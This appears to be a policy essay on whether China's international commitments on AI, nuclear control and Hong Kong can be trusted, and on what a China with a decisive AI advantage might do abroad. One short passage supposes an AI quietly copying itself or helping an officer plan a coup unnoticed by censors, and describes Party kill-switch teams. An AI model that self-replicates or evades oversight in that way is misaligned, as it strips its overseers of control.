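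Critics disagree about what the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is for, but neither of the outcomes they describe would require China to break a promise. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to make state control of information look like normal international practice. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese rules to spread with Chinese models and data centres rather than through WAICO's documents.

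### Who decides to fire?

China has also made promises about military AI directly to the United States. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The meeting was the first time the two countries had said this together.

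When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, neither country gave up anything it was known to want. Jake Sullivan said afterwards that the statement did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and he called it "a good place to start" (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The two leaders set up no inspections, and it is hard to imagine what inspectors would look for, since either country could change its command software after they left.

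A year later, in December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed something slightly firmer, a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that 118 countries voted for it, nine against, and 44 abstained. China abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no, so Beijing has been no more evasive than its rivals on this subject.

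In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These agreements might prevent a war that nobody wanted, but they would not prevent one that a human leader chose to start.

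### When is a promise evidence?

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. A costly signal is one that a dishonest speaker would lose too much by imitating. Any shop can put up a sign saying its kettles are reliable, but a shop that sells bad kettles will lose money if it offers refunds. Similarly, a government's promise is informative only if a government that meant to break it would be less likely to make it than one that meant to keep it.

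Suppose a government intends to break a promise. Making the promise gains it some goodwill, B. If others punish it for the breach, it loses C, and the chance that they will be able to punish it is p. It will make the promise anyway if:

B > p × C

If making a promise earns goodwill worth 10, and breaking it carries a 30 percent chance of losing 100 to punishment, the expected loss from breaking it is 30. A dishonest government does better to say nothing, so a government that makes the promise probably means it. If the chance of punishment is only 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 5, which is less than the goodwill is worth. Honest and dishonest governments will then make the same promise, and the listener learns nothing from it.

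A decisive AI advantage would bring p, the chance of punishment, close to zero. But the value of a promise made today as evidence depends on the punishment its makers expect. Chinese leaders in 2023 were behind in AI and short of chips, so they are unlikely to have counted on becoming impossible to punish. Their promises may therefore be weak evidence of what they intended at the time. Whether those promises would restrain them or their successors after the balance of power had changed is a separate question.

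Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Two drivers approaching a narrow bridge, for example, have no reason to lie about who will go first. China and the United States both want to avoid a nuclear war started by a software error, so each has some reason to believe the other about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, even without inspections. They don't share an interest in how much influence China should have over the Philippines.

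| Promise | Why a government that meant to break it might still make it | What would keep it to the promise if nobody could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI to interfere in other countries | It pleases poorer countries and gives Beijing grounds to object to foreign influence in China | Only a lack of interest in interfering |
| Opposing technological monopolies | China gains from the principle while America has the best chips | Very little, since it would have to give away its own lead |
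| Keeping AI under human control | Nobody checks, and the Party's control counts as human control | The Party's own fear of losing power to a machine |
| Human control over nuclear use | Nobody can see inside another country's command system | Fear of an accidental war, and leaders' wish to keep the decision |

The Party is most likely to keep the promises that serve its own interests. Those promises would protect other countries from an AI that nobody controlled, but not from the Party.

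James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its promises more credible. It can sink costs, by giving up something at the outset that it cannot get back. China could do this by publishing its best models after it had overtaken America, because it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. A government can also tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. China could do this by letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres.

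Chinese companies already give up some revenue by publishing strong models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, points out that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone may use for free. But publishing also helps a challenger attract customers. If a Chinese lab took a long lead and Beijing still let it publish everything, that would be far better evidence than any declaration.

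### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the best test of how Beijing treats a promise the other side cannot enforce. Britain had ruled it as a colony since the 1840s, but the lease on most of the land ended in 1997, and Britain had no realistic way to defend the city or supply it with water. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand over the whole territory. In return, China set out in detail how it would govern Hong Kong, and the two countries registered the agreement with the UN as a treaty.

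China promised Hong Kong "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence. The city would keep its capitalist economy, its own currency and its own laws, and its courts would have the final say in its cases. The law would protect freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, and the right to strike. The city would have an elected legislature, and the local government would be responsible for public order. All this would stay unchanged for 50 years, until 2047. Deng called the arrangement "one country, two systems". The treaty provided for no court or arbitrator to settle disputes about it.

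For some years, Beijing largely kept its word in Hong Kong. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a proposed security law, and the local government withdrew it. Newspapers attacked the Party, and tens of thousands of people gathered every June to remember the dead of Tiananmen. But in 2014 Beijing ruled that voters could choose their chief executive only from candidates approved by a mostly loyal committee, which set off 79 days of street protests. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance.

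In 2019 Hong Kong's government proposed a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. Organisers estimated that up to two million people, in a city of 7.5 million, protested against it. The protests turned violent, and police arrested more than 10,000 people. That November, pro-democracy candidates won about 85 percent of the seats in local elections and took control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

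Beijing responded by imposing a national security law on 30 June 2020, without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The public could not read the text until it took effect that night. The law created four broad crimes (secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces), with sentences of up to life in prison. The chief executive picks the judges who may hear these cases, judges usually refuse bail, and trials can take place without a jury. Beijing also opened a security office in the city, and local courts have no power over that office.

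In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, but the number that voters elect directly fell from 35 to 20. A committee now checks that every candidate is a "patriot". Turnout fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in December 2021, and was about 32 percent in 2025.

The reshaped legislature then passed a further security ordinance in March 2024, 11 days after the government introduced it. All 89 members who voted supported it. The ordinance covers treason, espionage, sabotage and "external interference", and raises the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if a foreign force is involved. The first person convicted under it got 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan.

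By the national security law's fifth anniversary, in June 2025, police had arrested more than 320 people for national security offences and courts had convicted 165. In the largest case, prosecutors charged 47 politicians and activists over an unofficial primary in 2020, in which about 600,000 people voted. The organisers wanted to win a majority in the legislature and vote down the budget, which under Hong Kong's constitution could eventually force the chief executive to resign. The court ruled that this plan was a conspiracy to commit subversion. It acquitted two defendants and sentenced the other 45 to between four and ten years in prison. In February 2026 another court sentenced Jimmy Lai, the 78-year-old founder of the newspaper Apple Daily, to 20 years for colluding with foreign forces and publishing seditious material.

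### Did China break its word?

Beijing says it saved "one country, two systems" rather than ending it. Protesters had broken into the legislature, wrecked railway stations and thrown petrol bombs, and a street cleaner had died after someone threw a brick at him. Some activists had asked Washington to impose sanctions. Beijing argues that every country has laws against subversion and that national governments usually write them. Hong Kong's constitution had required the city to pass such a law since 1997, and after 23 years the city still had not done so. Beijing adds that Britain has no right to supervise a city it gave back, and that for most of its rule Britain appointed governors from London and allowed no elections to the legislature.

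Some of this is right. The violence was real, and the street protests did end. The Joint Declaration doesn't promise that voters will choose the chief executive, or say how many legislators they should elect. Deng said in 1987 that people could go on criticising the Party after the handover, but warned that Beijing would have to step in if they used democracy as a cover for turning Hong Kong into a base against the mainland. Beijing has also kept its economic promises. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and free movement of money, and in 2025 companies raised more from new share listings there than anywhere else.

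But restoring order did not require imprisoning a newspaper owner for 20 years or trying people who had planned to vote against a budget. China had promised freedom of the press and of association without an exception for critics of the Party. Britain declared in March 2021 that China was in "ongoing non-compliance" with the Joint Declaration. In July 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, called on Hong Kong to repeal the national security law and stop applying it in the meantime. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, criticised how quickly legislators passed the 2024 ordinance.

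China kept its promises to Hong Kong about money but broke those about politics. This is roughly what we would expect if Beijing keeps promises when breaking them would be punished. Investors can move their money to Singapore if the courts stop enforcing contracts, but a jailed legislator has no similar way to retaliate. Hong Kong had also become less valuable to Beijing, as its economy went from about 18 percent of the size of the mainland's in 1997 to less than 3 percent in 2020.

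Breaking the political promises did have consequences. Washington ended Hong Kong's special trade status and put sanctions on senior officials, including the chief executive, Carrie Lam, who said she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. Britain offered a route to citizenship to millions of residents. The damage elsewhere was small. When the UN Human Rights Council discussed the law in the summer of 2020, 27 countries criticised it and 53 supported China.

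Deng may well have expected to keep the bargain he made in 1984, since he wanted Hong Kong's money and hoped to attract Taiwan with the same offer. But later leaders can break even a sincere promise if they decide that it endangers their rule. This is a harder problem than deceit for anyone relying on a promise about AI, because even knowing exactly what Xi intends now would not solve it.

The lesson applies most strongly to Taiwan. Beijing still offers it "one country, two systems". In policy papers of 1993 and 2000, Beijing also promised not to send troops or officials to the island after unification, but it dropped that promise from a new paper in 2022. Hong Kong is weaker evidence about how Beijing would treat Brazil or Indonesia, because Beijing regarded the protests as a rebellion on its own soil, and it has kept its border treaties. Its record suggests that it is most likely to break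 a promise when keeping it seems to threaten the Party's control of a place it considers Chinese.

### The Spratly Islands and a promise about hacking

In September 2015 Xi stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on the artificial islands, and missiles followed in 2018.

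Xi had stated an intention without defining militarisation. Beijing later said that a country may put necessary defences on its own territory, and that the American warships sailing past were the ones militarising the sea. The Chinese defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot readied when someone shows off his strength at the front door. A reader of the 2015 statement could not have guessed that it allowed for missiles. The AI initiative is just as flexible, because Beijing could describe almost any operation abroad as a defence of its own sovereignty.

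During the same visit, Xi promised that China would not hack foreign companies to steal secrets for its own businesses. This time Washington had sanctions ready. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese break-ins at foreign companies had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which Beijing denied. If the Americans were right, China kept the promise best while it had something to lose by breaking it.

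### No first use of nuclear weapons

China's promise about nuclear weapons has lasted much longer. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, it said that it would never "at any time or under any circumstances" be the first to use them, a promise the United States has never made. China has kept that promise for 62 years, through border fighting with the Soviet Union and a war with Vietnam, and repeated it in an arms control paper in November 2025. It also promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none.

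For decades, China's nuclear forces were better evidence of its intentions than its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China had the money and skill to build thousands of warheads but kept a few hundred at most, and it stored most of them away from their missiles. Such a force could retaliate but was badly suited to a surprise first strike. A government that secretly planned to strike first would have been unlikely to accept that handicap for so long.

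That evidence is getting weaker. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024, and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos and is working on the ability to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles. Beijing may simply fear that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could destroy a small force. The buildup does not break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but missiles kept ready to launch on warning could also be used in a first strike.

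The promise's wording also raises doubts. Chinese strategists have debated whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles would release it from the promise. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would also consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival, though China has not yet faced the kind of defeat that would test the promise. Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of America's nuclear forces, told senators in 2020 that he could "drive a truck through" the policy. His remark shows how little the promise reassures the people it is meant for, but it is not evidence of what China would do.

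A decisive AI advantage would make it easier for China to keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If China could use drones and hacking to disable Taiwan's defences and keep American forces away, it could occupy the island without needing nuclear weapons.

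## Does a regime that seeks its own security leave other countries alone?

Many people who expect restraint from the Party argue that it cares more about staying in power than about running the world. The people most able to overthrow it live in China, they say, so it would use AI mainly there. Ruling foreigners would be expensive, make new enemies, and do little to keep the Party in power. China's spending gives this argument some support. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2019) notes in *A World Safe for Autocracy* that by 2011 the country's internal security forces cost more than its army.

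A dictatorship that cares only about its own survival might not want an empire, but it will still interfere in other countries if it thinks some of the threats to its survival are there.

### Would the Party keep AI on a short leash?

A Party that fears every rival source of power might also fear its own AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies China's leaders, said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that these leaders are "very afraid" that somebody, outside the country or even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp the Party's power. He said they therefore want a way to stop everything, and consider developing it just as important as developing the AI.

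Part of Shih's evidence is that Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, both oversees science policy and runs the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission. Shih expects the commission to stay in charge of AI because the leadership cares most about security. He thinks the Party will place people with the authority to switch off advanced AI in every government agency and company that uses it. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek can already do this, since every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

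He says they would act if, for example, a model produced material about Falun Gong faster than the censors could remove it. People watching for banned content might not notice an AI that was quietly copying itself or helping an officer plan a coup.

Shih also relies on Ding's January 2025 speech at Davos, which Shih summarises as a warning not to go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) quotes Ding as saying that a driver without "control over the brakes system" can't "confidently press the accelerator". In this version, Ding wants safety controls so that China can develop AI quickly.

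Fear of a coup is a better reason to expect restraint abroad. An AI that could defeat Japan's armed forces could presumably also defeat the guards around China's leaders, so whoever commanded it could replace Xi. Rulers who fear coups often divide their armies or keep them weak. Xi has purged most of his Central Military Commission and may not want to give the remaining generals such a weapon. But he could also keep control of it himself. Controls that made the AI obey him would also give him the obedient AI he would need to coerce another country.

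### Chips, jobs and speed

Beijing sometimes puts other goals ahead of fast progress in AI. In 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but it has capabilities that Chinese chips can't match. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On the mainland, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier.

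Beijing seems to have refused 600,000 useful chips because it does not want to depend on American technology, which is different from wanting AI to advance slowly. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. A government preparing for a long contest with Washington might do the same, but one that expected AI to decide the balance of world power within three years would be unlikely to leave the chips in storage.

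Beijing has also tried to protect workers from AI. KPBS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) describes how Zhou earned 300,000 yuan a year checking language models' answers in Hangzhou. When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a lower position with a 40 percent pay cut, and dismissed him when he refused. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that Party planners seem willing to put a stable labour market first, as the economy slows and many young people are out of work.

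In October the State Council's General Office issued national guidelines on AI and jobs. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that officials should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in industries that employ many people. Zhang and Fan's *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026) reports that they should also assess the risk to jobs from high-impact AI projects.

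This fits the regime-security argument, since large numbers of unemployed people might protest. But these restrictions are light. The Hangzhou court objected to Zhou's dismissal and the size of the pay cut, but it did not forbid the company to automate the job. The State Council only encouraged companies to warn workers before deploying AI on a large scale, and the same guidelines called on officials to press on with the AI+ Initiative. Rules about dismissing office workers also don't slow hacking by the army.

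In other ways, Beijing is pushing AI forward. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Xi met its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and big technology companies rushed to adopt its model. Shih himself expects the state to spend heavily and to help DeepSeek get chips. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) puts the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If officials still define the industry as they did in 2017, China passed its trillion-yuan target for 2030 five years early. More than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

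The State Council also wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027, although the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that it has not explained how penetration will be measured. In July 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) treats his presence as a sign that Beijing now sees AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

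The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) reports that China hopes military AI will give it an overwhelming edge, and that Chinese military analysts discuss using AI to control the will of an enemy's top decision-makers. The article calls the Party's obsession with security a "straitjacket" that the Party could loosen whenever it liked.

The Party seems to restrict AI where it threatens censorship or jobs, and to promote it where it adds to national strength. If so, the Party restricts AI least in the uses that other countries have most reason to fear.

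### Threats that start abroad

China's rulers have reason to worry about exiles. In October 1896, Qing dynasty diplomats in London seized the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen and held him in their legation for 12 days, intending to ship him home. The British press took up his case, and the diplomats had to release him. Sun spent much of the next 15 years raising money from Chinese communities overseas. In January 1912 he became the first president of the Chinese republic, and the last emperor abdicated six weeks later.

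Foreign journalists can also embarrass the leadership. In October 2012 the New York Times reported that relatives of Wen Jiabao, then the premier, had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. Beijing blocked the newspaper's website. The Times later said that Chinese hackers had spent four months inside its computers while it was working on the story and had stolen its employees' passwords. Beijing denied involvement. With a decisive AI advantage, the Party could probably read the files of any newspaper in the world.

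Successful democracies threaten the Party less directly, by showing Chinese citizens an alternative. Taiwan's elections are the most awkward example, since the voters are mostly ethnic Chinese. According to APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss told a Stanford seminar that the Party has been on guard against "peaceful evolution" since most other communist governments collapsed. The phrase refers to Western countries gradually undermining communist rule through ideas and contact.

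A rival's AI could combine all these dangers. It might help exiles organise, get censored news into China or find Party officials who were willing to defect. The Party has some reason to fear this, since Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. Chinese leaders who believe he means it would have to see American data centres as a threat to their rule, even if they had no wish to govern Americans.

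### How many exiles does Beijing pursue?

Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, publishes the most widely used count of transnational repression. It recorded 1,219 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024, involving 48 governments. China was responsible for 272 of them, or 22 percent, more than any other country. Freedom House counts killings, assaults, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations that its researchers find in public sources. It leaves out threatening phone calls, hacking and pressure on relatives, so the total covers only a small part of what exiles describe.

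The Uyghur Human Rights Project and the Oxus Society, a research group in Washington, counted only cases involving Uyghurs, but over a longer period, from 1997 to March 2021. They found 1,151 detentions in other countries and 395 deportations, extraditions or renditions to China. The two databases overlap and follow different rules, so adding their totals would be a mistake.

Threats are harder to count. For an investigation published in 2025, ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. About half said that police or security officers had harassed their relatives in China. The journalists looked for people who had been targeted, so we can't use the interviews to estimate what share of Chinese people abroad have had such experiences.

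Other governments seize exiles for China more often than Chinese agents do. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghurs it had held for more than ten years. Other countries had offered to take them, but a Thai deputy foreign minister said China might have retaliated if Thailand had sent them elsewhere. Germany and the United States can refuse to hand exiles over. If China had a decisive AI advantage, they might have to fear retaliation as Thailand did, and exiles would have nowhere safe to go.

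These numbers are small compared with the millions of Chinese people who live abroad, and Beijing's aim is to silence its own critics, not to govern Thailand. But it has already used its power over other countries to reach people under their protection, so even now it does not fully leave those countries alone.

Hong Kong's example suggests that the Party might keep pursuing exiles even after suppressing opposition at home. By 2023 the authorities had jailed or silenced most of the city's opposition, yet that July the police began offering rewards of HK$1 million (about $128,000) for information leading to the arrest of activists living abroad. A Party that felt completely safe at home might still lose interest in exiles, because a video made abroad could no longer start a revolt in China.

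### Australia's barley and wine

China also punishes governments that criticise it. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid. China's ambassador told an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. The following month, China suspended imports from four large Australian abattoirs and put tariffs of 80.5 percent on Australian barley. It later imposed tariffs of up to 218 percent on wine and unofficially restricted imports of coal, cotton, timber and lobsters. Australian wine sales to China, which had been worth about a billion Australian dollars a year, almost disappeared.

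Officially, Beijing was enforcing ordinary trade and food safety rules. But in November 2020 its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints that had little to do with those rules. They included Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G network, its laws against foreign interference, its public funding for a research institute that criticised China, and hostile reports in its media.

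The pressure mostly failed. Australian farmers and mining companies found other buyers for their barley and coal. China did not restrict iron ore imports, because its steel mills could not replace the Australian supply. Australia kept its laws and in 2021 agreed to obtain nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. After a new government in Canberra adopted a friendlier tone, China removed the barley tariffs in August 2023 and the wine tariffs in March 2024.

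Smaller targets have conceded more. Beijing froze relations with Norway after the Nobel committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo, even though the Norwegian government does not control the committee. In 2016, Norway signed a statement promising not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Companies often concede faster. Weiss describes how American Airlines, Delta and United removed references to Taiwan from their websites in 2018 at Beijing's insistence.

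Australia could resist because it had other customers and sold something that China needed. If it relied on Chinese AI to run its hospitals and banks, and nobody else sold anything comparable, neither advantage would help. Beijing could then present its 14 complaints again and expect Australia to give in.

The complaints give some idea of what it would ask for. Nearly all were about China or Chinese companies, and none was about Australia's taxes or schools. Even so, a country loses an important part of its democracy if it lets a foreign government decide what its newspapers print and which foreign-influence laws it may keep.

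### Who buys Chinese surveillance systems?

Selling surveillance technology is a less direct way to affect how other countries are governed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) reports that at least 80 countries have adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology.

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of 1,636 facial recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China exported much more of this technology than other countries did, even allowing for its success in other advanced products. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China. They were especially likely to do so after unrest at home.

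In an earlier version of the study, Beraja and colleagues checked whether these governments simply preferred to buy from China. They did not find the same pattern in imports of other advanced Chinese technology, or in imports of AI from the United States. Chinese surveillance AI in particular seems to attract governments that want more control over their people.

The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but the cameras may not have caused it. A president who has just faced large protests might buy cameras, arrest journalists and pack the courts in the same year, all as part of a crackdown he would have carried out even without the cameras.

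Sceptics say the buyers were already repressive, which fits Yoo and Mueller's argument that technology does not by itself make a government repressive. According to Democracy Digest's *How AI became the autocrats’ new toolkit*, the analyst Paul Scharre agrees that China is not forcing its model on unwilling customers, and thinks many governments are happy to copy it.

Uganda fits this description. President Yoweri Museveni had ruled for more than 30 years when his government used Huawei's facial recognition to track down protesters, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Ecuador fits it less well. It began installing a Chinese-built camera network in 2011 under a president with autocratic habits. According to Weiss, residents complained that the police had too few officers to watch the screens, and the government that took office in 2017 began investigating whether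 its predecessor had abused the system.

Many democracies use AI surveillance too. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) cites a Carnegie Endowment study in which 51 percent of advanced democracies had such systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. These figures show that a country can buy the technology without becoming a dictatorship, but they don't measure how police use it, and rich countries can afford more cameras.

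The sceptics' reply works better for autocracies than for the weak democracies in Beraja's data. In a weak democracy, a president may want to stay in office illegally but doubt that the police can stop the protests that would follow. With better surveillance, the president might decide to try. Better surveillance could also keep an existing dictator in power for longer.

Chinese companies sell surveillance cameras to foreign governments because those governments pay for them, which doesn't require a plan in Beijing. The sales are therefore good evidence that Chinese AI can strengthen repression abroad, but only weak evidence that the Party wants it to. That might change if the Party had a decisive advantage, because it could then choose which governments received the best systems and what they had to do in return.

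### How safe does the world have to be?

Weiss argues that Beijing wants to make the world safe for its own form of government and does not try to convert others to it. She thinks its system would be hard to copy anyway, because few countries have such a large domestic market or a ruling party that reaches so far into society. Even the "Chinese dream" slogan is about making China rich and powerful, which has little appeal to foreigners.

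She acknowledges that China does plenty of harm abroad, such as using its Security Council veto to shield other dictatorships and buying or putting pressure on Chinese-language media overseas. But she thinks the government is protecting itself case by case. In 2011 China voted to refer Libya's dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, to the International Criminal Court, and it did not block the resolution that authorised military intervention there. After that intervention helped to overthrow him, China became more careful and vetoed resolutions on Syria that it thought could lead to the same result.

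Weiss said at Stanford that Beijing's strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world", and China's dealings with elected governments support her. In 2018 Malaysian voters removed Prime Minister Najib Razak, who had signed large contracts with Chinese companies. His successor, Mahathir Mohamad, had campaigned against those deals and suspended work on a Chinese-built railway. In 2019 China agreed to cut the railway's price by about a third, and work resumed.

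Her critics think she underestimates how much China promotes its system. Edel and Shullman (2021), in *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, point to a speech in which Xi told officials to do more to spread the story of the Party's success. Foreign Affairs (2024) describes this as a soft sell, less open than America's promotion of democracy. *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, by Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, goes further and argues that Beijing is trying to "corrupt and destabilize democracies" because it feels insecure in a world led by a liberal power.

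Weiss agrees with them that the Party is insecure but disagrees about how far it will go as a result. Foot (2021) describes the same division among scholars, between those who think China only wants autocracy to be safe and those who think it wants to leave less room for liberal democracies. So people who agree that the Party mainly wants to survive can still make opposite predictions about what it would do to Australia.

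Weiss's side of the argument is more convincing about China's conduct so far. Her view is less helpful in predicting what a dominant China would do, because there is no obvious point at which the Party would feel safe enough. Today the Party puts up with hostile newspapers and elected critics abroad because silencing them would sacrifice too much trade and goodwill. Weiss says that fear of sanctions has limited China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine. If a decisive advantage removed these risks, the Party could make itself much safer than it is now.

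She also finds that Beijing is least willing to compromise on the issues most central to its legitimacy at home, and more flexible on others, such as UN peacekeeping. On this basis, a dominant China would be most demanding about Taiwan, exiles and criticism of the Party, and might care very little about how Brazil ran its courts.

### A leader that fears losing its lead

The regime-security argument is weakest on how the Party would treat other countries' AI. If its decisive advantage might not last, the Party would have a reason to stop rivals from catching up, even if its other aims were modest.

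In Fravel's account, fear of decline has often led China to use force. A permanent AI lead would remove that fear, but a temporary one would give Chinese leaders a new reason for it. If China could disable America's armed forces this year but American labs were likely to catch up within 18 months, Chinese leaders would know that they might never be this strong again, and that the next country to hold such an advantage might use it against them.

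Political scientists call an attack made for this reason preventive war. In simplified form, a leader gains from stopping a rival if:

(q₀ − q₁) × V > c

Here q₀ is the chance that the rival will overtake the leader if nobody interferes, and q₁ is that chance after the leader acts. V is how bad it would be to be overtaken, and c is the cost of acting. If V is 100, reducing the chance from 20 percent to 8 percent is worth 12 to the leader. If cutting off the rival's chips would achieve that at a cost of 5, the leader would probably do it. Taking control of the rival's whole AI industry might reduce the chance to 1 percent, which would be worth another 7, so the leader would go that far only if the extra control cost less than 7.

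At present, the losses from taking over another great power's industry would far exceed the gains. A decisive advantage might make those losses small. The Party could then become much more aggressive even if its goals stayed the same.

The same reasoning applies to democracies. In 1963 American officials asked whether Moscow would help stop China from getting the bomb, and some considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Since 2022 Washington has tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting China's access to chips. Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. An American government with a decisive advantage would face the same temptation as Beijing, and Chinese leaders presumably know this.

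Countries that are behind in AI also have a motive to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. A leading country that expects sabotage has another reason to strike first.

The desire for security does not always lead to an attack. President Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 not to strike China's nuclear sites without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later, and the United States accepted this. But Americans could be fairly sure that a few Chinese bombs would not bring down their government, while Party leaders might be less sure that their rule would survive an American superintelligence.

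Xi may be less patient than Johnson was. Shih says that Xi, who suffered badly in the Cultural Revolution, learned from it never to be on the losing side of a political struggle. As leader, Xi formed a coalition against whichever rival threatened him most, removed that rival and then turned to the next. Domestic politics is an uncertain guide to foreign policy, partly because some foreign rivals have nuclear weapons. Still, Xi seems unlikely to let a dangerous competitor catch up.

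America's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, because the Party would have the most reason to stop American AI, and the United States is the country best able to retaliate. Beijing might therefore prefer to sabotage American AI in secret rather than use open force. It might make its open demands to countries that have no nuclear weapons but supply essential hardware to the AI industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them.

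### How much would Beijing need to control?

A government that wanted to prevent rival AI could control only a few essential supplies, or it could control much of another country's political life.

| What Beijing might control | Limited version | Extensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Decide who may buy the most advanced ones | Own or supervise every factory that could make them |
| Data centres | Inspect the largest and cap their computing power | Monitor every computer that could train or run a powerful model |
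| Researchers | Hack a few leading labs and sabotage dangerous projects | Watch scientists everywhere and ban some kinds of research |
| Governments | Threaten sanctions against those that break the rules | Remove leaders who refuse to enforce them |

The limited version would resemble the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors into their nuclear plants, but they still choose their own governments. Under similar Chinese rules for AI, Canada could keep its elections, courts and newspapers but could not develop a system as strong as China's. It would also have to trust Beijing not to ask for more later, because it could not refuse.

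The limited version is most likely to be enough if powerful AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and chips from a handful of factories. But cutting countries off from those chips could encourage them to make their own. ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding warns that American export controls may be speeding up China's efforts to make advanced chips, and Chinese controls could have the same effect on Europe or India.

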